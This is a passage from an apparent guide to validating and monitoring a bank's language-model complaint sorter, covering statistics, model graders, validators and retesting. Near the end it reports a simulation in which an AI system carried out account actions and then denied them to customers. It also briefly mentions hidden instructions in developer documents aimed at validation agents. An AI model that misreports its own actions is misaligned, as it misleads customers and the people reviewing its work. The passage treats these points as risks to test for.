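$V_{\text{item}}$ arises because some questions are harder than others, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ because the model can answer the same question correctly with one wording and wrongly with another. Suppose the bank tries five prompts on 1,000 complaints and accuracy averages 92%. The model gets 60 complaints right with four prompts and wrong with the fifth, and its results on the other 940 never change. Then $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.06 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0096, the total variance is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736, and wording accounts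 for 13% of it. For some models in the study, wording accounted for as much as half. The researchers ran each version only once, so their figures also include any variation between identical runs.

Changing the wording can also change which model looks best. In 63% of cases, a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models that Romanou and colleagues compared. A bank choosing between two vendors should test both vendors' models with several wordings.

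When testers try many prompts, one will score well by luck. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) warns that testers could use measures of prompt sensitivity to search for a format that inflates the score. The usual safeguard is to choose the prompt on one set of complaints and report the result on another. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the cases for tuning and the rest for the final test, though it notes that the size of each set matters more than the percentages. For this bank, that split would leave about 250 of the 1,000 complaints for the final test, and the margin of error would double from 1.7 to 3.4 points either way. The bank would do better to label a few hundred extra complaints for tuning and keep all 1,000 for the final test.

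### Fixing the scoring rule

Two teams can have identical replies and still report different scores if they treat invalid answers differently. Suppose the sorter gets 920 complaints right, gets 60 wrong and gives no valid answer to 20. If the scoring program counts invalid answers as errors, accuracy is 92%. If it drops them, accuracy is 920 out of 980, or 93.9%. The first rule is better for the sorter, because an invalid answer leaves work for a person. The bank should also report the number of invalid answers separately, since a better prompt or parser may fix those without changing how the model classifies complaints.

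Some test programs don't read the model's reply at all. They look up the probability the model gives to each possible answer and choose the highest. This tends to penalize longer answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Programs often correct for length by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\ln P(a \mid \text{question})}{\text{characters in } a}$$

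Suppose the model's log probability is −1.0 for "escalate" and −1.5 for "do not escalate". A program that compares these values directly chooses "escalate". If it first corrects for length by dividing each value by the number of characters in the answer, the scores are −1.0/8 = −0.125 and −1.5/15 = −0.100, so it chooses "do not escalate". Two versions of the test software can therefore produce opposite decisions from the same model probabilities.

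The way a test asks for answers can have a large effect on published scores. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collects the scores that different sources reported for the same models on ARC-Challenge. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on a public leaderboard that compared the probabilities of the full answers, and 78.6% in its developer's own report, where the model had to give the letter of the right answer. Its lead over the older Llama 2 13B was less than a point on the leaderboard and 11 points in the developer's report. These models are several years old, but anyone comparing scores from two sources can still have the same problem.

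The OLMES standard settles such choices in advance and gives the reason for each. It fixes the wording around the question, five worked examples for each task, and the scoring formula. If a benchmark has more than 1,500 questions, OLMES samples 1,000 of them with a stated seed, so that everyone gets the same ones. It also specifies a space before each answer letter, because "A" and " A" can be different tokens. Ai2, the institute behind OLMES, has since built a broader testing tool on it. OLMES covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks, so a bank can't use it to test complaint sorting, but its level of detail is a good model for the bank's own instructions.

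### Running the test and filing the record

The International Network recommends starting with a few cases to catch bugs, and marking every log as a debugging, tuning or final run. Otherwise, a second team could easily mistake a trial run for the final result. Testers should also read some of the replies, especially the failures, because an average score won't show whether the model misread the instructions or refused to answer. Once the final run begins, nobody should change the prompt, the labels or the code. If a bug turns up, the bank should fix it, give the test a new version number and keep both sets of results.

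The run manifest described earlier covers the model, prompt, settings and saved replies. To repeat the whole test, a second team also needs to know how the bank chose the complaints, labelled them and calculated the score:

| Item to keep | What the second team can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sampling rule, date range and seed | Draw the same sample, or a new one in the same way |
| Labelling instructions and each person's original labels | Check the answers and see how often people disagreed |
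| Incident number for each complaint | Find complaints that share a cause |
| Every prompt tried, with its tuning score | Judge whether the bank chose the final prompt fairly |
| Scoring code and the rule for invalid answers | Turn the same replies into the same score |
| Result for every complaint in every run | Find the decisions that changed |
| Changes made after the plan was approved | Separate planned results from later choices |

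*EvalSafetyGap* gives a shorter list of the minimum that published studies should report: the exact prompt template, the sampling settings, the question order, the number of prompt versions and the rule for combining results. These details would be enough to repeat the run, but not to check the labels.

In January 2026, NIST announced its own draft guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to the Princeton University comment, the draft recommends that evaluators consider reporting results for each question as well as the average, and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. NIST had not listed a final version by early December 2026, so a bank that follows the draft should record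 which version it used.

### How much 920 out of 1,000 proves

With 920 of 1,000 complaints right, the measured accuracy $\hat p$ is 92%. If the complaints are a random sample and unrelated to each other, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{1000}} = 0.92 \pm 0.017$$

or 90.3% to 93.7%. The whole interval is above 90%, so the sorter passes on either reading of the requirement.

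But complaints are often related. When a card payment system fails, dozens of customers may write about it, and a model that misreads one of their letters will probably misread others. Ten such letters contain less information than ten letters on different subjects. If complaints come in groups of $m$ and the correlation between results within a group is $\rho$, the variance rises by a factor of

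$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 1,000 complaints provide about as much information as 526 unrelated ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √1.9, and the interval becomes 89.7% to 94.3%. Its lower end is now below 90%, although the model made the same 80 mistakes.

The bank could respond by testing more complaints. To bring the lower end up to 90% at the same measured accuracy, it needs

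$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.92 \times 0.08 \times 1.9}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}350$$

Even with 1,350 complaints, a model whose true accuracy is 92% would fail about half the time, because its measured accuracy would come out below 92% and the lower end of the interval would then fall below 90%. For an 80% chance of passing, the bank would need about 2,750 complaints. It would need fewer if it drew only one complaint from each incident, which removes most of the correlation. The test would then measure accuracy per incident, which may differ from accuracy per complaint if the model is less accurate on large incidents.

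The sample of serious complaints is much smaller. If the sorter catches 92 of 100, the simple formula is less reliable, because the sample is small and the share is close to 100%. The Wilson interval works better here:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z$ = 1.96, the interval runs from about 85% to 96%. The same formula gives the 74% to 89% range in ISED's example. The sorter might miss anywhere from one serious complaint in 25 to about one in seven, and a manager would feel very differently about those two rates.

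The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the bank would need about 400 serious complaints to halve it, which would give an interval of about 89% to 94%. If the bank adds 300 serious complaints to the original file of 1,000, they will make up 31% of the test but only 10% of the real post. The bank should then calculate accuracy separately for serious and routine complaints and combine the two figures with weights of 10% and 90%, instead of counting correct answers across the whole file.

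### What more runs can and can't fix

Repeating the test on the same complaints seems like a cheap way to get a more precise answer. It helps less than people expect, because two things make the measured accuracy uncertain. The model may answer the same complaint differently from run to run, and the bank tested only some of the complaints it might receive. With $n$ complaints and $k$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

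$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{k}\right)$$

$W$ is the variation between runs on the same complaint, and $B$ is the variation between complaints. More runs reduce only the second term.

The sorter gives its usual answer 64% of the time on the thirty borderline complaints, so $W$, the variance between runs on the same complaint, is 0.03 × 0.64 × 0.36, or about 0.007. The total variance for a single run is 0.0736, which leaves about 0.067 for $B$, the variance between complaints. The margin of error is 1.68 points with one run and 1.60 with a hundred runs, which take 100,000 requests. Adding 100 new complaints to a single run would also reduce it to about 1.60 and take only 1,100 requests, although people would have to label the new complaints.

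How much extra runs and extra questions help depends on the task. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on the statistics of AI testing, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models tended to answer each question consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, more of the variation was between repeated answers to the same question. Extra runs would therefore help more on the fallacy questions, and extra questions would help more on the table questions.

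NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on the test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of questions they represent. A bank can check whether a software update changed the sorter by comparing benchmark accuracy before and after, and repeated runs will make the comparison more precise. To decide whether to trust the sorter with next month's complaints, the bank needs generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error.

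Where repeated runs are worthwhile but expensive, statistical models can produce better estimates from a few runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a curve to the success rates across all the cases, so that the estimate for each case also uses results from the others. Its estimates from five runs per task were close to those from 80. The method can also treat prompt wordings as cases, which would let the bank estimate how much its score varies with the wording from relatively few runs.

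### What the second team should find

The second team needs to know beforehand how close its result has to be. Mandl and colleagues treat two outputs as equivalent if they match on the properties that later steps in the process use. For the sorter, that means the label and nothing else. The permitted difference depends on what the second team repeats. These are the differences that chance would keep within the stated limit in about 95% of attempts:

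| What the second team does | Likely difference from 920 |
|---|---|
| Scores the saved replies again | None |
| Sends the same 1,000 complaints to the same model, once each | Up to 7 complaints |
| Draws and labels 1,000 new complaints | Up to 24, or 33 if complaints come in the related groups described above |

In the first row, any difference points to a fault in the code or the record. The second row allows only for the thirty borderline complaints. If the team gets 905, something else has changed, perhaps the vendor's model or an unrecorded setting. The third row is the hardest test, because new people apply the labelling instructions to new letters. A result of 890 would suggest that the instructions are unclear or that the first sample was unusually easy.

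The team should start with the saved replies, since that takes minutes and rules out the simplest mistakes. It should then compare individual decisions as well as totals, because totals can match even when some decisions have changed.

### Publishing the test or keeping it unseen

Outsiders can check a published test, but developers may train later models on it. ISED proposes keeping part of every test private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. If the model does much better on the public questions, it was probably trained on them. The right share to keep private is unsettled, but ISED thinks it has to be large, because developers can use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training.

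NIST is trying a different approach, in which models are tested on data their developers never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will begin with models that handle images as well as text. The program started with three tests and results from a single model, according to NIST, so a bank can't yet use it to choose a model for sorting complaints.

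The bank can't publish its complaints because they contain customers' private details. Within the bank, the second team has to see the test, but the developers who write the prompts should not. The bank can give the developers the tuning complaints and store the 1,000 test complaints where only the validators can open them. If it wants to tell outsiders about the test, it can publish the sampling method, the prompt, the results and a few invented letters.

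If a vendor hosts the model, the bank sends it all 1,000 complaints every time it runs the test, and the vendor could train on them. The contract should forbid this, and the bank should still replace some of the complaints each year. Developers also learn from repeated results. If the validators reject six versions of a prompt and the seventh passes, it may have passed partly by luck, even if nobody on the development team has read any of the test complaints. Testing the final version on a fresh sample would check for this.

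### Using a language model as the grader

A simple program can check the sorter's labels, but free text is harder to score. Suppose the bank also has the model write a short summary of each escalated complaint for the specialist. Checking a thousand summaries for accuracy against the original letters takes a person weeks, so many testers use another language model, often called a judge or grader, to score the summaries against written criteria.

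Graders make mistakes, some of them systematic. Romanou and colleagues cite several studies in which model graders preferred their own text. A bank should therefore use different models to write and grade the summaries. It can check for other biases with small experiments, such as adding polite filler to an inaccurate summary to see whether the grade improves.

The International Network considers checking a grader against human judgements one of the most important steps in automated testing. Romanou and colleagues did this when they used a model to confirm that their altered questions still had the same answers. The model judged 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark. For the riskiest changes, three experts also judged 35 examples each time, so the researchers could measure how often the experts agreed with the model and with one another. Agreement among the experts is needed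 to interpret their agreement with the model. If two experts agree on only 92% of summaries, a grader that agrees with each of them 92% of the time is doing about as well as a person.

To see how a grader's errors enter the result, suppose people would approve 90% of the summaries. The grader passes 95% of the good ones and, wrongly, 20% of the bad ones. It will then pass

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.875$$

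or 87.5%. If it grades 1,000 summaries, the usual formula gives an interval of 85.5% to 89.5%, which doesn't even include the true figure. Grading more summaries would only make the bank more confident in the wrong answer.

One remedy that the International Network mentions is prediction-powered inference, which corrects the grader's average with a smaller sample that people have also judged:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{grader's average on the large sample} + \text{average of (human − grader) on the small sample}$$

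Suppose people and the grader both judge another 200 summaries, chosen at random. People approve 180. The grader rejects 9 of those and approves 4 of the 20 that people rejected. The human approval rate is therefore (9 − 4)/200, or 2.5 points, higher than the grader's, so the corrected estimate is 87.5% + 2.5% = 90%.

The margin of error is now 4.1 points, twice as wide as before, because it includes the uncertainty about the grader. The 200 human judgements alone would have given a margin of 4.2 points, so grading 1,000 extra summaries narrowed it by only 0.1 points. If the grader had disagreed with people on only two of the 200, one in each direction, the margin would have been 2.3 points. A grader is worth having only if it agrees with people very closely, and the bank needs the human judgements to check that.

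The grader also has versions, settings and a retirement date. If an update makes it pass 40% of bad summaries instead of 20%, the pass rate rises from 87.5% to 89.5% although the summaries are the same. The bank should record the grader's exact version, prompt and criteria, and save its replies as well as the sorter's. Before the vendor retires a grader, the bank can have the old and new versions grade the same saved summaries, and have people check any that receive different grades.

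## Carrying out the validation and reaching a verdict

Before the bank can decide whether to use the sorter, an independent validator has to check the test results, run further tests, and recommend that the bank approve the sorter, limit its use or reject it.

### Who can do the work

The bank can use its own validation team, hire an outside firm or accept an assessment that the vendor commissioned. An internal team knows the complaints policy and can read customers' letters without a new contract, but it may never have tested a language model. An outside firm may have that experience but lack the team's knowledge of the policy and ready access to the letters. *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, from the industry association ProSight, describes outside validation as defensible if the validators have the expertise and authority to challenge the model's owners. Outsiders rarely have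 authority inside a bank, so a senior manager with the power to act on their report should take responsibility for it. The Federal Reserve text likewise advises banks to oversee outside validators and build their work into the bank's own model-risk management.

The vendor's assessor is in the weakest position, because the vendor chooses and pays the assessor and sets the scope. The assessor has also probably never seen the bank's prompt or complaints. The assessor's report may still help with questions the bank can't investigate, such as the security of the vendor's servers.

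The validator needs to be able to write new test cases, run the system, read every failure, and block or limit the system's use. A validator who gets only a spreadsheet of scores from the developers can check little beyond the arithmetic.

Two tests in Singapore show how important access is. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, paired organizations that use generative AI with outside testers. The ground rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required testers to examine applications that were live or intended to go live, not just the underlying models.

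AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) describes how the accounting firm PwC tested a chatbot that staff at the bank UOB used to answer questions about companies' public reports. PwC wrote its own set of correct answers, based on ten companies. But UOB withheld its exact prompts and allowed tests only in a sandbox, an environment separate from live work. The case study therefore calls the measured performance a proxy for that of the deployed tool.

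AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes PwC's test of a tool that drafts emails to Standard Chartered's wealth-management clients. The bank supplied the system prompts, and PwC turned them into a checklist of requirements. A language model graded the drafts against the checklist, and human experts scored some of them to check the grader. However, the bank generated the drafts in its own environment, so PwC had to trust that it had received all of them.

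The case studies describe how PwC tested the tools but omit the scores, so readers can't tell how well the tools worked. According to the case studies, PwC spent about 520 hours on each test, and the banks spent about 80 and 100 hours. The language models that helped with the testing cost a few hundred dollars at most, so a bank that wants an independent test should budget mainly for people's time.

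Supervisors have also started running trials. Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA (2025), reported that banks in its first generative-AI sandbox had found and verified practical ways to reduce hallucination (false statements that sound plausible). In the UK, the FCA (2025) promised to publish an evaluation of its live-testing programme after about 12 months.

### Vendors' evaluations and graders from the same family

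Even an honest vendor evaluation usually covers a different task with a different prompt. *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, by Resaro, another tester in the Singapore pilot, reports that the same model could pass or fail hallucination tests depending on the prompt's structure and the subject.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measured how much the system around a model can matter. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, simulated a bank with 11 groups of conduct rules, such as a customer's right to withdraw from a loan within 14 days. Four downloadable models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and whether anything checks its actions. For example, one harness put the whole rulebook in the prompt, while another made the model search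 for the relevant section. A program scored each case from the actions the system carried out and the messages it sent.

Averaged over the four models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across the harnesses. But one model's share ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, which moved it from last place to first, while another's barely changed. The test of whether harnesses affect models differently was inconclusive (p = 0.07), so the changes in ranking may be due to chance. The models were also of moderate size and ran without reasoning, so the results may not apply to stronger ones. Even so, a range of more than 11 points for one model is a good reason not to accept a score from someone else's harness.

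In one harness, a second copy of the same model reviewed each action and message before the system carried it out or sent it. Violations fell from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%, and the system didn't refuse permitted requests more often, so a same-model reviewer can be a useful safeguard. But on the loan-withdrawal rule, the system handled 66.7% of cases correctly with or without the reviewer, probably because both copies made the same mistake in counting days.

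A grader from the same family as the model under test provides weak evidence because it may share the model's mistakes. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) adds that graders favour output from their own family as well as their own text, and that several graders can agree on a wrong answer because they share blind spots. The paper recommends using graders from different families.

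Breeden thinks shared bias comes mainly from vague questions. Staff should write a list of specific statements that must be true of a compliant message, instead of asking a grader whether the message is ethical. This is good advice, but it probably wouldn't fix arithmetic errors. Huyut's reviewer had the written rules, though not as a list of statements, and still didn't improve the results on the withdrawal dates. A few lines of ordinary code would be a better check on a 14-day limit.

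Banks may also use AI agents to help with the validation itself. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) warns that comparing an agent with manual work can make gains from ordinary automated tests look like the agent's own. A fairer comparison is with the same automated tests run without the agent. The paper also treats documents from the model's developers as untrusted input, because they could contain hidden instructions to the agent.

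### The March 2025 validation scheme

Bhattacharyya and colleagues set out a scheme that matches each risk of a generative model with something for the validator to review or test. They organized it around conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis, as the 2011 guidance did:

| Part | Risk | Proposed review or test |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The vendor shares little about how it built the model | Review published research on the model and the reasons for choosing it |
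| | Text data need manual labels and may leak private details | Check privacy, sampling and the quality of the labels |
| | A poorly designed prompt or configuration | Review the reasons for the prompt, fine-tuning and settings |
| | Lack of transparency | Try to trace each fact in the output to the source text |
| | Bias against some groups | Compare results between groups |
| | No justification for choosing this approach | Compare it with other models, including simpler ones |
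| Outcomes analysis | Complex output that varies between runs | Measure several aspects of quality and try to replicate the output |
| | Poor performance on new text | Change the input slightly and compare the outputs |
| | Weakness in rare or hostile cases | Group similar inputs and look for groups with poor results |
| | False statements | Run hallucination tests |
| | Unacceptable tone | Run tests for offensive language |

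The developer has to explain the choice of prompt and settings, and the validator judges the explanation. The validator should also check the input length limit. If a customer sends a 60-page file of correspondence and the software cuts off the end, the model may never receive the page about a stolen pension.

The robustness tests use small changes of wording and spelling, like those described earlier. If the system retrieves documents, the tester can also change their order. At the complaints bank, the validator could shuffle the policy passages sent with the 100 serious complaints and count how many more decisions change than in an ordinary rerun.

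Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three ways to look for false statements, all of which suit the sorter's summaries better than its labels:

- A separate model takes the original complaint and one sentence of the summary, and estimates how likely it is that the sentence contradicts the complaint.
- The same model writes the summary several more times. If nine versions give the loss as $4,000 and one gives $40,000, the odd one is suspect.
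- A model identifies the key facts in the summary, turns them into questions and answers the questions separately. The tester then compares the answers with the summary.

The second method misses any error that the model makes every time. All three methods use models that make their own mistakes, so people have to check a sample, as with any model grader.

The scheme tests tone separately because an accurate summary can still be unacceptable. A fact check would not catch, for example, a summary that correctly reports a missing payment but calls the customer hysterical. The scheme uses specialized models to look for such language in a large set of outputs.

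The comparison with simpler models is the part a bank might most easily skip. Suppose a logistic regression on word counts catches 91 of the 100 serious complaints, costs almost nothing, and gives the same answer every time. Using the language model to catch 92 would then be hard to justify.

The scheme shows that a bank can fit the risks of generative AI into the framework it already uses for other models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no results, so their paper doesn't establish whether the tests find the intended faults. They also set no pass marks or sample sizes, and they concentrate on generated text rather than classification. A validator can use the scheme as a checklist but has to decide how much testing is enough.

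### The verdict on the complaint sorter

Suppose the bank's managers approved a test plan before the final run. The plan required the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy to be at least 90%. It also required the whole process, including any human review, to catch at least 90% of serious complaints.

The sorter got 920 of 1,000 complaints right. After correction for complaints that share a cause, the interval for its accuracy runs from 89.7% to 94.3%, so it narrowly misses the first requirement. It caught 92 of the 100 serious complaints, and the true rate could be from about 85% to 96%. The vendor has said when the model's training data ends but hasn't described the sources, so the model may have done better on some of the older complaints because its training data included later information about them.

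Payzun and colleagues list three possible outcomes of a validation: approval, conditional approval and rejection. Full approval would mean relaxing the bank's own rule after seeing the result. It would also put some customers at risk. If the bank receives 1,000 complaints a month in the same mix as the test, the sorter will escalate 164 and leave 836. About eight of the complaints it leaves will be serious (4 to 15, given the uncertainty), and nobody will read them in time.

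Rejecting the sorter is easier to defend, because it missed a requirement. But staff would keep reading complaints in order of arrival, and a report of a stolen pension could wait for days behind letters about late statements. Staff make mistakes too, and Breeden argues that a language model should have to do as well as the people in the same role, but the bank hasn't yet measured how many serious complaints its staff miss.

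Under a limited approval, specialists would receive the 164 escalated complaints immediately, and other staff would read the remaining 836 within two working days. This works only if the staff notice the serious ones, which make up about one in a hundred. People are bad at spotting rare cases. Breeden cites studies in which airport screeners and inspectors of nuclear-weapon parts missed more of what they were looking for when it was rare. People also come to trust an automated system that is usually right.

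The bank should therefore test the reviewers before it relies on them. Suppose it slips 60 known serious complaints into their queue over several weeks, choosing difficult ones like those the sorter misses, and the reviewers find 45. That is 75%, with an interval of 63% to 84%. Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure a control by the share of bad outcomes it removes:

$$E = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{with control}}}{P_{\text{without control}}}$$

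The sorter alone misses 8% of serious complaints. If the reviewers find three-quarters of those, the whole process misses 2%, so $E$ is 1 − 0.02/0.08, or 75%. Even at the pessimistic ends of both intervals, where the sorter misses 15% and the reviewers overlook 37% of those, the process misses less than 6% and meets the second requirement.

Limited approval is the best choice here, although it saves no reading time at first. About 92 of every 100 serious complaints will reach a specialist at once, and the bank will gain the evidence it lacks. Running the sorter in shadow mode, where nobody acts on its decisions, would produce similar evidence with less risk, but serious complaints would wait as long as they do now.

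The written verdict could be quite short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Limited approval from January 4, 2027 |
| System | The configuration in the manifest for run CS-041, with no changes |
| Permitted use | Moving complaints to the front of the specialists' queue |
| Prohibited use | Closing complaints, replying to customers, or exempting any complaint from human review |
| Reasons for the limits | Lower end of the accuracy interval is 89.7% against a required 90%; catch rate for serious complaints could be as low as 85%; vendor has not described its training sources |
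| Conditions | Staff read every complaint that the sorter does not escalate, including those with no valid answer, within two working days; the bank plants 20 known serious complaints a month; validators label 2,750 complaints received after launch, without seeing the sorter's decisions |
| Stop rule | Staff go back to reading everything in order of arrival if reviewers find 12 or more missed serious complaints in a month, or find fewer than half of the planted ones |
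| Expiry | June 30, 2027, or 30 days before the vendor retires the model, if that is earlier |

The vendor can't have trained this version on complaints that arrive after launch, so the new sample removes most of the doubt about hindsight. The sample is also the size calculated earlier for an 80% chance of passing. Six months should bring about 600 serious complaints, and if the sorter again catches 92% of them, the interval will narrow to about 90% to 94%. Without the expiry date, the bank might never make the second decision. In June the validator should recommend lighter review if the results are good enough and rejection if they aren't.

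### Monitoring the sorter

The bank needs to monitor even a fixed version of a hosted model, because the complaints change, as do the products they concern and the software around the model. Breeden argues that monitoring should take priority over validation, partly because language models keep learning from new data, but a fixed version doesn't learn from the bank's complaints.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest comparing a model's answers, such as those to the daily probes described earlier, with either the previous period's answers or a stored baseline. The bank should do both, because comparing only with the previous period can miss a slow change. If the share of "escalate" answers on a complaint falls by three percentage points a month, no single month's drop looks alarming, but after six months the share has fallen from 64% to 46%.

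Probes can't detect new kinds of complaint, so the bank also needs figures from human review. Reviewers should find about six missed complaints a month, which is 75% of eight. If nothing has changed, there is about a 2% chance that they will find 12 or more. If the sorter's miss rate doubles, the chance is a little over half, so the stop rule could easily take two months to trigger. A lower threshold would react faster but cause more false alarms.

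A second person could also recheck a sample of the complaints that reviewers have cleared, but the bank would learn much less from this than from planted complaints. With only about two serious complaints left among 830, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them in fewer than one month in four. The easiest complaints to plant are copies of serious ones that specialists already have, since no customer has to wait while the bank tests its reviewers.

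The planted complaints also correct the live figures, which overstate the sorter's catch rate. Suppose 600 serious complaints arrive over six months. The sorter escalates 552, and the reviewers find 36 of the 48 it missed. The bank knows of only 588, so the catch rate appears to be 94%. Dividing the 36 by the reviewers' 75% success rate gives 48 missed complaints, which lowers the estimated catch rate to 92%.

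The bank should open an incident record for any missed complaint that causes harm, even if the monthly total is normal. The record should include the complaint, the decision, the date someone noticed, the harm and the cause, which could be the model, the prompt, the parser or the reviewer. Staff should then search for similar complaints and add the case to the set they rerun after every change.

If a later version can act on customers' accounts, reviewers must read the record of its actions as well as its messages. In 26% of violations in Huyut's simulation, the system carried out an action and then denied it in its message to the customer. Typically, it processed a late loan withdrawal and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. A scripted reply from the customer may have encouraged this behavior, so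 the true rate is uncertain.

Finally, the bank needs a fallback. Breeden warns that organizations keep using a faulty system when they have no replacement ready. While staff still read every complaint, the bank can switch the sorter off immediately. If it later cuts the review team because the results are good, it will lose that option unless it keeps trained staff available or runs a second system on a small share of complaints.

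### When to test again

Payzun and colleagues recommend treating a new model, prompt, guardrail or retrieval system as a controlled change that calls for targeted tests. Some changes need more than that:

| Event | Retest |
|---|---|
| New model version or vendor | Full: the whole test with repeated runs, plus complaints newer than the new model's training data |
| New use, such as mortgage complaints or automatic replies | Full: a new definition of serious errors, a new sample and new labels |
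| New harness or new tools | Full, because the same model can perform differently |
| New wording in the prompt | Partial: one run of all 1,000 complaints, with repeated runs of the serious and borderline ones |
| New document source or complaints policy | Partial: check the retrieved passages, and relabel and rerun the complaints affected by the change |
| New parser | Partial: apply it to the saved replies and compare the decisions |
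| Probes reveal an unexplained change | Partial at first, with tighter limits on use until someone finds the cause |

A partial retest should become a full one if the results are worse than chance variation would explain. New uses are the easiest trigger to miss because nobody has to change the software. For example, a manager might start using the sorter's labels to decide which complaints deserve compensation. The Federal Reserve text advises further analysis and a review of existing controls whenever a bank extends a model beyond its original application.

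### Reconstructing one decision a year later

Suppose the sorter marks a complaint "do not escalate" in January 2027, the reviewer agrees, and the customer disputes the decision in January 2028. The bank needs the complaint as it arrived, with any attachments, the label the parser stored, and the time. It also needs the same request, reply and version details that the run manifest records for a test.

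The bank should also record which staff member reviewed the complaint, when, what they could see and what they decided. It should keep the complaints policy and the validation verdict that applied that day. Otherwise, it might judge the January 2027 decision by a rule it introduced in June.

These records contain private information, and Payzun and colleagues caution against logging more of it than necessary. The bank should restrict access and set a deletion date, which must fall after the last day a customer could bring a dispute.

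By January 2028 the vendor may well have retired the model. A version released in September 2026 would be sixteen months old, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted only fourteen. The saved reply would still show what the model answered, but not how often it would have answered differently. So when the vendor announces a retirement date, the bank should run every complaint already in dispute through the model perhaps 100 times and keep the replies. It can't do this for disputes that haven't started, so the original record has to be good enough without a rerun.

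The most useful step is to have an experienced person read the complaint and decide whether it needed a specialist under the January 2027 policy. This requires no model, and it answers the question the customer is most likely to care about. Running the complaint through the replacement model would show only what the new model does. Asking either model to explain the old decision is no better because, as Breeden points out, an explanation is another generated answer, and the model cannot observe its own inner workings.

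### Signs that a validation has gone wrong

The developers may have tested a different configuration from the one in use. One sign is a mismatch between the test and live escalation rates. If 16.4% of complaints were escalated in the test and 11% of the first 1,000 in live use, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors. A change in the mix of complaints could also explain the gap, so the validator should run some of the live complaints through the test system. If its decisions differ from the live ones more often than decisions differ between ordinary reruns, the two systems aren't the same.

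A report may present the best of several runs as if it were the only one. The vendor's bill is a good check, because a bill for 10,000 requests is inconsistent with a report of a single run of 1,000 complaints. With thirty borderline complaints, the best of ten runs would score about 924 when the average is 920. This small gain can be enough to put a system over a threshold, and the gain can be much larger if the developers also tried different prompts.

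When developers have tuned the prompt on the test complaints, accuracy is usually lower on new ones. The prompt may contain signs of this tuning, such as an odd instruction about joint accounts that happens to fix three test cases. The validator should also ask which complaints the developers used to choose the prompt.

Banks also list human review as a safeguard without measuring it. Reviewers who almost always agree with the system may be right, or they may have stopped reading, and the time they spend on each complaint helps show which. If one person clears 836 complaints in an eight-hour day, each gets about 34 seconds, which isn't long enough to notice a stolen pension mentioned in the fourth paragraph of a letter. If the bank doesn't know what share of planted complaints its reviewers find, the validator should give the review no credit in the verdict.

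## Whether rules written for conventional models fit language models

The complaints bank validated its sorter by adapting methods that banks and supervisors developed for credit scores. Many bankers doubt that those methods suit language models. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which represents large US banks, told the White House in an October 2025 letter that the 2011 guidance was "not the appropriate framework" for AI models whose outputs vary. PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025) reports that BPI blamed the guidance for delays of up to nine months in approving new or updated tools. Less than six months after the letter, the agencies left generative AI out of the new guidance.

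The case against applying the framework combines several separate claims, and some are much stronger than others.

### Outputs that vary

In a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) call traditional validation "ineffective" for models that can give different outputs for the same input. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) traces the problem to validators' assumption, held for thirty years, that a model run twice would give the same answer.

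That history leaves out simulation models, which banks have long used to price options and estimate losses. These models use random draws on purpose. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 years of loan defaults to estimate the chance of losing more than $50 million in a year. If the true chance is 1%, about 100 of the simulated years will show such a loss, with a standard deviation of about 10, so about 95% of runs will give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%.

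A validator who writes a separate version of the simulation should expect the two estimates to differ by up to about 0.28 percentage points. If the developer reports 1.0% and the validator gets 1.2%, the results agree. If the validator gets 1.5%, one of them has almost certainly made a mistake. Fixing the seed would reproduce the developer's run exactly, including any coding errors. This approach is compatible with the Federal Reserve text, under which validation is expected to inform judgements about "acceptable performance ranges".

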